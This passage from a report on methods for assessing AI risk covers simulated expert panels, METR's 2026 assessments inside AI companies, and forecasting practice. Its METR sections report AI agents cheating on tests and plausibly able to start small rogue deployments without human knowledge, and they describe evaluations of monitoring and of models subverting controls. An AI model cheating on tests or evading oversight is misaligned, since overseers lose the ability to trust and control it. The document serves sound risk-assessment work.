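The clearest case of conformity in this research occurred among experts simulated by language models. The ransomware study's background sheet stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The experts then had to estimate the average ransom. The researchers meant the average among victims who pay, because the risk model applied the 30 per cent separately. All the human experts understood this, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, which is 30 per cent of $550,000. Using that figure in the model would have counted the 30 per cent twice and reduced the estimated ransom losses to less than a third of the correct amount.

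On each panel, one simulated expert had read the question correctly. After seeing the group's answers, the one on the Claude panel cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The one on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly attributed the disagreement to others, who seemed to be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6 per cent of $550,000.

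The Claude panel's revised answers were closer together but less accurate. The same could happen on a human panel whose members see only averages and ranges. If they also see the reasons behind an unusual answer, they might discover that only the person who gave it understood the question.

The five roles also add little diversity. In the ransomware study, answers to probability questions from different roles on the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after feedback. Answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely changed this. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore closer to one respondent than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by first-round answers and by disagreement between models.

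These two models were no longer the leading ones by late 2026, and newer ones may well estimate better. But one of the main reasons to interview people is to learn about incidents nobody has written about, which a simulated expert can't report. Simulated panels seem more useful for finding ambiguous questions before a study begins, or for checking how much new evidence changes an estimate.

### Missing outcomes and scarce experts

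None of these methods solves the problem that there are few outcomes to check the answers against. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They also found few people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. They expect the shortage to be worse for biology than for hacking, because biology has less in common with AI. A panel on biological risk may therefore have to combine people who know AI with people who know biology.

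Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe further difficulties in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Engineers estimating the risk of a nuclear accident can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. It is also hard to get well-calibrated numbers from specialists. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are.

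These criticisms come from insiders trying to improve the methods. Malcolm Murray helped to write both papers. He, Jackson and Raman are also contributing authors on the Delphi study, as is Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of national security practitioners. Many of the study's contributing authors served on its panel. These studies are therefore less independent of one another than they appear.

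Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out an attack, then comparing the predictions with the results. They also suggest checking their models against security companies' records. One model predicts that ransomware groups will each carry out substantially more attacks of a certain kind once AI can solve nearly all BountyBench tasks. Security companies should be able to detect an increase that large, but proving that AI caused it would be hard while both AI and the attackers' other methods were changing.

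## METR's 2026 assessment of risk inside four AI companies

In early 2026, the nonprofit METR studied AI risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by testing their AI systems. The assessment took about three months, as fast as many interview studies, but relied much more on tests and company records than on experts' opinions. This removed some of the source bias that affects interviews. However, the companies supplied much of the evidence and decided which non-public details METR could publish.

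### How METR gathered its evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published an assessment of all four in May, after the companies approved what it could disclose.

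METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. The table sorts the main evidence by origin, using the list in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

| Question | Evidence METR could observe itself | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
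| What could agents do? | Results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents |
| Would they attempt harm? | Cheating during METR's tests | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, experiments |
| Could an attempt succeed? | Tests of models' reasoning, and of Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company | How the companies built, trained and monitored their models |

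In one of the benchmarks, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents completed some tasks that would take a person weeks. Such results don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to talk, but they still need checking, because METR found that some apparently successful agents had cheated.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its summary attached no probabilities to these conclusions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. A few good tests can support the conclusion that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, but the conclusion that they couldn't make one highly robust needs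 a more thorough search, because METR had to rule out abilities that its tests might have missed.

### What the companies still controlled

METR based some of its reasoning on the absence of known incidents. For example, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the companies would have noticed such an action and told METR.

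Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that it has happened. If there was an 80 per cent chance that METR would have heard about it, hearing nothing lowers that probability to about 2 per cent (0.02 / 0.92). If the chance of hearing was 30 per cent, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent (0.07 / 0.97).

METR also relied on the companies' word for some facts about training, including that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Its best protection against this dependence was a separate exercise, proposed by an Anthropic employee outside the four-company assessment. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring software directly. METR had no equivalent test at the other three companies, so the result may not apply to them.

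The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed several interesting supporting details without telling readers where.

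An industry can look safer than it is if companies can withdraw from an assessment without the public knowing. Suppose ten companies take part and two have serious problems. If one of those two withdraws, readers see a problem at one company in nine instead of two in ten. METR names four participants, but under the rules outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew.

METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected the report. METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but METR did so partly to keep the companies' goodwill. To its credit, METR disclosed this. In an update for supporters, it called the report "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risks to date, which may be correct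 but is METR's own judgment of its work.

The terms of METR's reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal Anthropic document, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it has allowed.

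### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's next large assessment, which looked more closely at a single company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews, roughly as many as Bollinger and colleagues held for their study of open-source intelligence, but they could compare what people told them with internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

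METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
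| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR left open two explanations for the estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

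METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Any conclusion about whether AI is speeding up its own development depends much more on this guess than on the benchmark trend, but outsiders have far less evidence for checking the guess.

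### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended significantly on redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

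Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing.

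For these points, readers have to trust someone else's word that the evidence is good, much as they do with Gladstone's anonymous sources. METR's judgement is easier to assess because its name is on the report, it gives ranges, and it describes what is missing. But METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a somewhat different figure from the same files.

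There are two reasons to doubt that METR simply adopted Anthropic's view. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with Anthropic's public wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

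This difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold at about twice the earlier rate of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. The private report therefore contained information that could have changed how a reader understood the public one.

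We can't easily tell which conclusion would have suited Anthropic better. Cotra notes that the company discussed the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Fast progress may attract investors but may also alarm regulators.

Press reports dropped some of METR's qualifications. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair summary, but it omits that METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than judgement about what to research next.

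### What staff thought

Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are much less consistent than the benchmark results. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent said the company's Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Cotra writes that by November, staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold increase from internal models.

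Cotra tests the later figure with a simple model. Better AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from research discoveries. To double overall progress through research alone, Cotra reasons, discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments are equally important, the relation is:

Speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

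If computing power grows at its usual rate, labour must become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²) for discoveries to come two to three times as fast. Discoveries also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, close to the staff's twelve.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model could have matched a wide range of staff estimates. The square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 for labour. Exponents from 0.4 to 0.6 give a required increase of between about 3 and 16 times, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder to find.

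In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already treated a staff survey as weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and respondents' poor calibration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should do the surveys and interviews instead. This would help with framing and might make employees more candid, but it wouldn't help those who can't tell how long their work would have taken without AI. An evaluator needs records of output or an experiment to estimate that.

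### Assessors who work inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made more lasting arrangements for outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

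Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR's experience with the four companies suggests that an evaluator who wants to return the next year also depends on the company for an invitation.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements of differing scope and length with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

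These agreements seem to give less access than OpenAI had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable questions.

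Limited access can still produce useful evidence if readers know the limits. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a right that METR's pilot only partly provided. Apollo's assessment will run into 2027, so it is too early to know how well this right works when an assessor and OpenAI disagree.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to calling such work auditing. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be open, so that researchers can develop standards by arguing about it. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and descriptions of incidents, but a weaker one for publishing details that would help a competitor build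 more capable AI. An embedded assessor may be the only outsider who can see those details.

### What the NSA's director told Senator Warner

A well-known claim from June 2026 shows how much harder it is to check testimony. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, had told him about a test of Anthropic's Mythos. *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (Mishra, 2026) quotes Rudd as saying that the model had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all" of the classified systems. The article cites The Economist for this and links to the Russian broadcaster RT, so its readers are several steps from the test.

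| Step | Public support |
|---|---|
| Someone tested Mythos on classified systems | Officials' comments in the press |
| Rudd learned the result | None |
| Rudd described it to Warner | Warner's word |
| Warner repeated it publicly | Several press accounts |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes the finding as confirmed, but adds that US officials said Mythos had found flaws quickly, not exploited them. Finding a flaw is often only the first step towards breaking into a system, so if the officials were right, a test did take place but the most alarming part of the claim was wrong.

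The number of systems is also unclear. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* limits the claim to systems that the NSA and Cyber Command manage, while IBTimes UK also refers to nearly every system the model was tested against. Suppose the government has 1,000 classified systems, the NSA tested 20 and Mythos found flaws in 18. Mythos would have found flaws in almost all the systems tested, but in less than 2 per cent of the government's classified systems.

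Rudd was well placed to know the result, and nothing suggests that Warner misquoted him. But Warner did have a related political concern. Five days later, his office released *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), in which he argued that staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency left the country vulnerable to attackers with AI tools. The NSA has not publicly corrected him, but this is weak evidence that he was accurate, because the agency may not want to discuss classified systems even to correct a mistake.

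Later accounts added new errors. Henderson's *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours* dates the exercise to 11 June, the day Warner spoke. The blog Virtual Uncle describes a widely shared screenshot captioned "BREAKING: NSA confirms", although no agency had confirmed the claim. A reader who counted these articles as separate confirmations would be counting Warner's remark several times, as happens with circular reporting.

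A transcript of the hearing could confirm Warner's exact words, but not what happened in the test. To establish what happened, an independent reviewer would need the list of systems, a description of the access Mythos had at the start, and a record of what it did on each system. The reviewer could then publish the number of systems and the definition of a break-in without revealing the flaws.

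## Which practices reduce anchoring, groupthink and source bias

Randomised experiments support a few remedies for these biases, while several others are based on logic and studies of past failures. The table compares the main assessments and forecasting records on features that might explain how well they did.

| Case | Time taken | Main sources | Use of numbers | Treatment of dissent | Outcomes checked |
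|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US estimate on Iraq | 3 weeks | Informants, images, intercepts, older reports | Confidence levels with no numerical meaning | Some dissents printed, one dispute hidden | Yes |
| Canadian intelligence forecasts | Part of longer research | Analysts' own research | Probabilities in drafts, words in final reports | Managers reviewed drafts | Yes |
| Friedman's survey of officials | Quick answers | Officials' general knowledge | Mostly probabilities | Everyone answered alone | Yes |
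| British cyber assessments | Not stated | Classified intelligence, industry, open sources | Words tied to ranges | None published | Partly, as some are too vague |
| Bollinger and colleagues' study | 12 weeks | 14 interviews | Ratings such as "medium" | Reported in the chapters | No |
| Gladstone's two reports | About a year each | Over 200 and over 100 interviews | A few informal ranges | Three footnotes in the second report | A few forecasts, loosely |
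| LEAP | 44 minutes per expert per survey | 339 experts' forecasts | Probabilities with written rules | Written reasons on both sides | Some |
| Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study | 3 months of surveys | 272 experts' ratings | Probabilities | Anonymous comments | Not until 2030 |
| METR's four-company assessment | About 3 months | Tests and company records | None for the main conclusions | Companies could withdraw silently | Not yet |

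More time did not reliably produce more careful work. Gladstone had a year and still based its strongest published claim about Chinese spying largely on one man's word. METR finished in about three months and had much better evidence, because it could run tests. The Iraq estimate took three weeks, but its worst errors were already in the older material it reused.

None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of speed, because the fast and slow studies also had different questions, sources and reviewers. A sponsor could isolate it by giving several teams the same question, randomly assigning each team four weeks or four months, and scoring their forecasts.

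Some indirect evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared the project's forecasts at different points while a question was open. The Brier scores given here are half the published ones, to match the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, and lower scores are better. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.23 in a question's first week and 0.13 in its last. Superforecasters working in teams scored 0.125 in the first week, so they were about as accurate then as the untrained individuals were at the end, often months later.

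Forecasting is easier in the last week mainly because outcomes are nearly settled, so this comparison measures the value of news more than that of time to think. It still suggests that a sponsor with little time can improve accuracy a good deal by choosing forecasters with good records and organising them well.

### Protecting estimates from anchors

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have each expert write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's figure or the researchers' draft findings. Once experts have seen a number, researchers can't find out what they would have estimated without it.

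In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe forecasts made with the IDEA protocol, which starts with private estimates. Forecasters gave a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess, so that the guess could not anchor the range. The British COVID-19 survey asked for the best guess first, and its experts' ranges were too narrow. But the two studies asked different people different questions, and Hanea and colleagues did not compare the two orders. The reasoning for private first estimates is therefore strong, but the evidence is only moderate.

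Varying the order of questions prevents an early question from influencing later ones in the same way in every interview, though it doesn't remove the influence within each interview. It may also reveal a large order effect. Suppose a team uses one order in 12 interviews and the reverse in 12 others, and the answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two averages would extend about 21 points either way, so the team would easily miss an order effect of ten points. Preparing two versions of a question list takes almost no effort, but the case for doing so is based on judgement.

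Forecasters can also start from the base rate of similar events. Mellers and colleagues trained forecasters to do this, and those forecasters were more accurate. But the training also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from base rates.

Forecasts that start from a sensible base rate can still score badly on a single question. One of the project's questions asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the rate for past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such an event. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained individuals.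 Starting at 20 per cent was still sensible, since events with that probability should happen one time in five.

An interviewer who announces a base rate may anchor the expert to it. Interviewers can avoid this by asking experts, before they forecast, to name comparable events and estimate how often they occur. After the forecast, they can show the researchers' own figures and invite a revision. For the most serious AI risks, which have no agreed base rate, the expert's choice of comparison may be more informative than the resulting number.

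### Training people to resist anchoring

Training can reduce anchoring on test problems for months. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both explained anchoring and two other biases and suggested ways to counter them, such as considering alternative anchors. The game also tested players and gave them personal feedback. Of the 238 people who completed the laboratory session, 192 took another test 12 weeks later.

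| | Effect on anchoring straight after training | Effect 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Video | 0.80 | 0.66 |

By convention, an effect of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The video worked about as well as the game for anchoring, although the game did better on some of the other biases.

Morewedge and colleagues' experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement in people's scores after training could have come from taking a similar test twice. They used a different version of the test each time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their anchoring test was also less internally consistent than most of their tests for other biases. In *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game*, Adame, Valacich and colleagues likewise found that both a game and a slideshow reduced bias immediately.

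These experiments show that people can learn to avoid anchors in test problems, but not whether the training improves a risk assessment. A half-hour video is short enough to be worth trying with the researchers. Asking 24 senior interviewees to watch it would add 30 minutes to each hour-long interview, and some would probably refuse.

### What the Good Judgment Project found about groups

The Good Judgment Project provides the best experimental evidence on how forecasters should work together. In its first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and different amounts of contact with each other. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of others' forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Training took about 45 minutes and covered either probability, including base rates and common errors, or scenarios, which taught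 people to consider more possible futures. The table gives average Brier scores for the middle two weeks of a question.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| In a team | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

People in trained teams scored a quarter better than untrained people working alone. People who could see or discuss others' forecasts also did better than those who couldn't, which seems to contradict the advice to keep experts apart.

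The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because these scores are for individuals, while a research team usually reports the group's average. Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 10, 30 and 80 per cent. They see one another's answers and each moves halfway to the average of 40, which gives 25, 35 and 60. If the event doesn't happen, their average individual Brier score improves from 0.247 to 0.182, although only the expert who started at 80 has become more accurate. The group's average forecast is still 40 per cent, so its score stays at 0.16.

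Teams can also gain information, because members share articles and question one another's reasoning. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, though this may only mean that more motivated forecasters comment more. The teams also had extra training in how to criticise constructively and insist on good evidence. They met only online, and the website didn't systematically display members' predictions, so these results don't show that a conference call among colleagues would work as well.

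*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts from three years of the project. On average, the forecasters were overconfident by only three percentage points. About an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to one point. These volunteers were much better calibrated than Friedman's officials, but they made many forecasts on questions that closed within months and regularly saw their scores.

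The third part of the experiment was tracking, in which the researchers put the top 60 forecasters from the first year into five elite teams. These teams then beat all the other groups by a wide margin, which shows that skill persisted from one year to the next. But the researchers left none of the top 60 in ordinary teams, so we can't tell how much the elite teams added to their members' existing skill. Few research teams could copy this method, since they would first need a year of scored forecasts.

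### Independent answers, anonymous revision and dissent

These findings support collecting independent answers first, letting experts read one another's reasons, and then asking for a second answer in private. In Hanea and colleagues' data, from the same tournament, most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion became more accurate. The study had no group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain might have come just from answering a second time.

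Hanea and colleagues also doubt whether the benefits would hold among people who seek status or guard information. This is a serious concern for frontier AI, because employees of one company may not want to explain their estimates to employees of another. Anonymous written comments reduce the problem, but in a field with few experts, participants may recognise one another's arguments.

Experts' reasons matter as much as their numbers. Research that Hanea and colleagues cite suggests that feedback helps more when it includes people's reasoning, and that experts in a Delphi study can converge without becoming more accurate. The simulated expert who abandoned the right ransom figure to match the group is an example of such convergence.

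The case for publishing dissent is based on history, not experiments. In the Iraq estimate, the State Department's dissent on nuclear weapons gave readers a reasoned alternative that turned out to be right. Publishing a dissent helps readers decide whether to rely on the main forecast, though it doesn't make that forecast more accurate. A useful dissent comes from someone who actually disagrees, not an appointed devil's advocate. It includes a probability, the main reason for it and what the dissenter knows first-hand, because readers can learn very little from a bare statement that some experts disagreed.

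### Recruiting for disagreement and counting refusals

There is less evidence on source bias than on anchoring or groupthink. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the appropriate use and limitations of expert elicitation for frontier AI "remain underexplored". The remedies below are therefore based on arithmetic, past failures and judgement.

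A team planning 24 interviews could recruit under five rules:

- Interview eight people from each of three groups: staff of frontier AI companies, people who would have to respond to the harm, and outside researchers.
- Take no more than three people from any one employer.
- Find no more than eight through the team's own contacts.
- Ask every interviewee to name a well-informed person who would disagree with them.
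- Keep at least four of the last 12 places for people likely to dispute the findings so far.

The first rule could make a large difference. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2 within each group and zero between groups, the 24 interviews give as much information as ten independent ones. If all 24 people come from one group, they give only as much as 4.3. Real groups overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

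Deliberately recruiting critics makes the sample less representative. If a team seeks out six sceptics and then reports that a quarter of interviewees were sceptical, that share reflects whom the team chose to interview. Recruiting critics is useful for finding arguments and overlooked risks, but not for measuring how common a view is.

Refusals can also leave the views of most invitees unknown. At the acceptance rates of Gekker and colleagues (5 of 30) and Saeri and colleagues (163 of 826), a team would need about 120 to 145 invitations to get 24 interviews. If it sends 130 and 18 of the 24 interviewees endorse a finding, support is 75 per cent among interviewees but could be anywhere from 14 to 95 per cent among everyone invited. Reporting how many people in each group refused takes an hour or two and lets readers see whether, for example, nearly all the company security staff did.

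### Interests, direct knowledge and the origin of claims

Readers also need to know what interviewees stood to gain. Saeri and colleagues disclose that an Australian bank funded their study and reviewed its design, and that some panellists may have had commercial or policy interests. They argue that anonymity and aggregation limited the influence of individual interests. These measures do limit one person's bias, but averaging doesn't remove a bias many panellists share. A better check is to report results separately for people with and without a financial stake, if the groups are large enough to protect their identities.

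Assessors have interests too. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. The possible remedies they list include public declarations of interests and pooled funding. An interview team could at least state who paid for the study, who chose the questions and who could change the text.

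For each important claim, the interviewer should ask whether the person saw the event, inferred it or heard about it, and if they heard about it, from whom. The team can then try to reach the original source or find a document. This would have exposed the common origin of many of the reports about Iraq's mobile weapons plants, and it would show readers which of Gladstone's claims came from one person. Tracing every remark would take too long, so the team should trace only the claims that would change its conclusions if they were false.

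An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for direct knowledge. Hanea and colleagues found little sign that forecasters who gave narrower ranges were more accurate. They advise giving experts unequal weights only on the basis of past performance, not self-ratings, reputation with peers or citations.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to measure performance during the study itself. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

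1. The researchers write test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the researchers know them or soon will.
2. Each expert answers with a range and a middle estimate, usually the values they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.
3. The researchers score statistical accuracy, which is roughly the chance of seeing results at least this bad if the expert's stated probabilities were right.
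4. They score information, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. They multiply the two scores, drop experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold, and weight the rest in proportion to the product.

For example, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent range about once in ten questions. The chance of it falling outside seven or more times is about 1 in 110,000, so an expert with that result gets practically no weight, however narrow their ranges are. The table shows a made-up panel estimating the probability of an event.

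| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 77% | 20% |
| B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 23% | 50% |
| C | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0% | 90% |

With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 53 per cent. With Cooke's weights it is 27 per cent.

### The dispute over unequal weights

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether such weighting is worth the effort. According to Hanea and colleagues, the critics argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that the critics had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

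Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts. Cooke's method beat equal weights in 32 of them when they used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. That test favours Cooke's method because the weights were fitted to the answers, so they then set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and judged the result on the rest. Cooke's method won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

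Whether the weighted combination did better than equal weights depends on the measure. On the unseen questions, it had only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weights but about twice the information, so its combined score, the product of the two, was about 1.5 times as high. This is a clear gain for readers who value narrower ranges, but those most worried about overconfidence may prefer equal weights. That preference is reasonable for rare disasters, where a range that is too narrow can be dangerous.

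Earlier tests had given mixed results. In several of them, researchers left out one question at a time, weighted the experts by their performance on the rest, and then predicted the missing answer. Cooke argues that this method is unfair, using the example of a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert says it has an 80 per cent chance of landing heads, and another says 20 per cent. The experts deserve equal weight. But if a researcher leaves out one toss that landed tails, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combined forecast then gives tails a 32 per cent chance instead of 50, and scores badly on the missing toss.

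The method may also improve middle estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used data from 530 experts and 580 test questions in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. In a 2019 draft of the paper, they report that combining the experts' full distributions with performance weights improved on a simple average of their middle estimates by 58 per cent. Combining the distributions with equal weights improved on that average by 29 per cent, so half of the gain was available without using the test questions for weighting, as long as the experts gave ranges.

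Much of the favourable evidence for weighting experts by performance comes from Cooke, who invented the method. Hanea and colleagues tried his weights on one group's forecasts and found only a slight gain, which was not statistically significant. In Colson and Cooke's data, the method works best when the panel includes at least one expert with high statistical accuracy. In four of the 33 studies, it did worse than equal weights however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

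A four-week study of AI risk should usually weight experts equally and ask them for ranges. Scoring 24 experts on ten test questions, at two minutes each, would take eight hours of their time in total, and writing the questions would take perhaps two more days. Good questions are hard to find because people who follow AI closely must not already know the answers. Skill at predicting AI test scores may also be a poor guide to skill at predicting harm.

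### A four-week protocol with 24 interviews

The following plan assumes three researchers and a sponsor who wants to know whether AI agents will cause serious security incidents at the companies that use them.

**In week 1**, the researchers send about 130 invitations under the recruitment rules above. They should send these a few weeks earlier if many interviewees are senior officials. They watch a training video on bias, then separately write down what they expect to find, so they can later notice if the findings merely repeat their expectations. They also draft three forecasting questions and test the wording on two people outside the sample.

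In week 2, the researchers hold the first 12 interviews. Each begins with the interviewee's interests and direct knowledge. The interviewee then reads a short note on overconfidence, names some comparable events, and writes down a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess for each question. Open discussion follows and takes most of the hour. The researchers reverse the question order in half the interviews. At the end of the week, they check which groups and arguments are missing and choose the remaining interviewees to fill those gaps.

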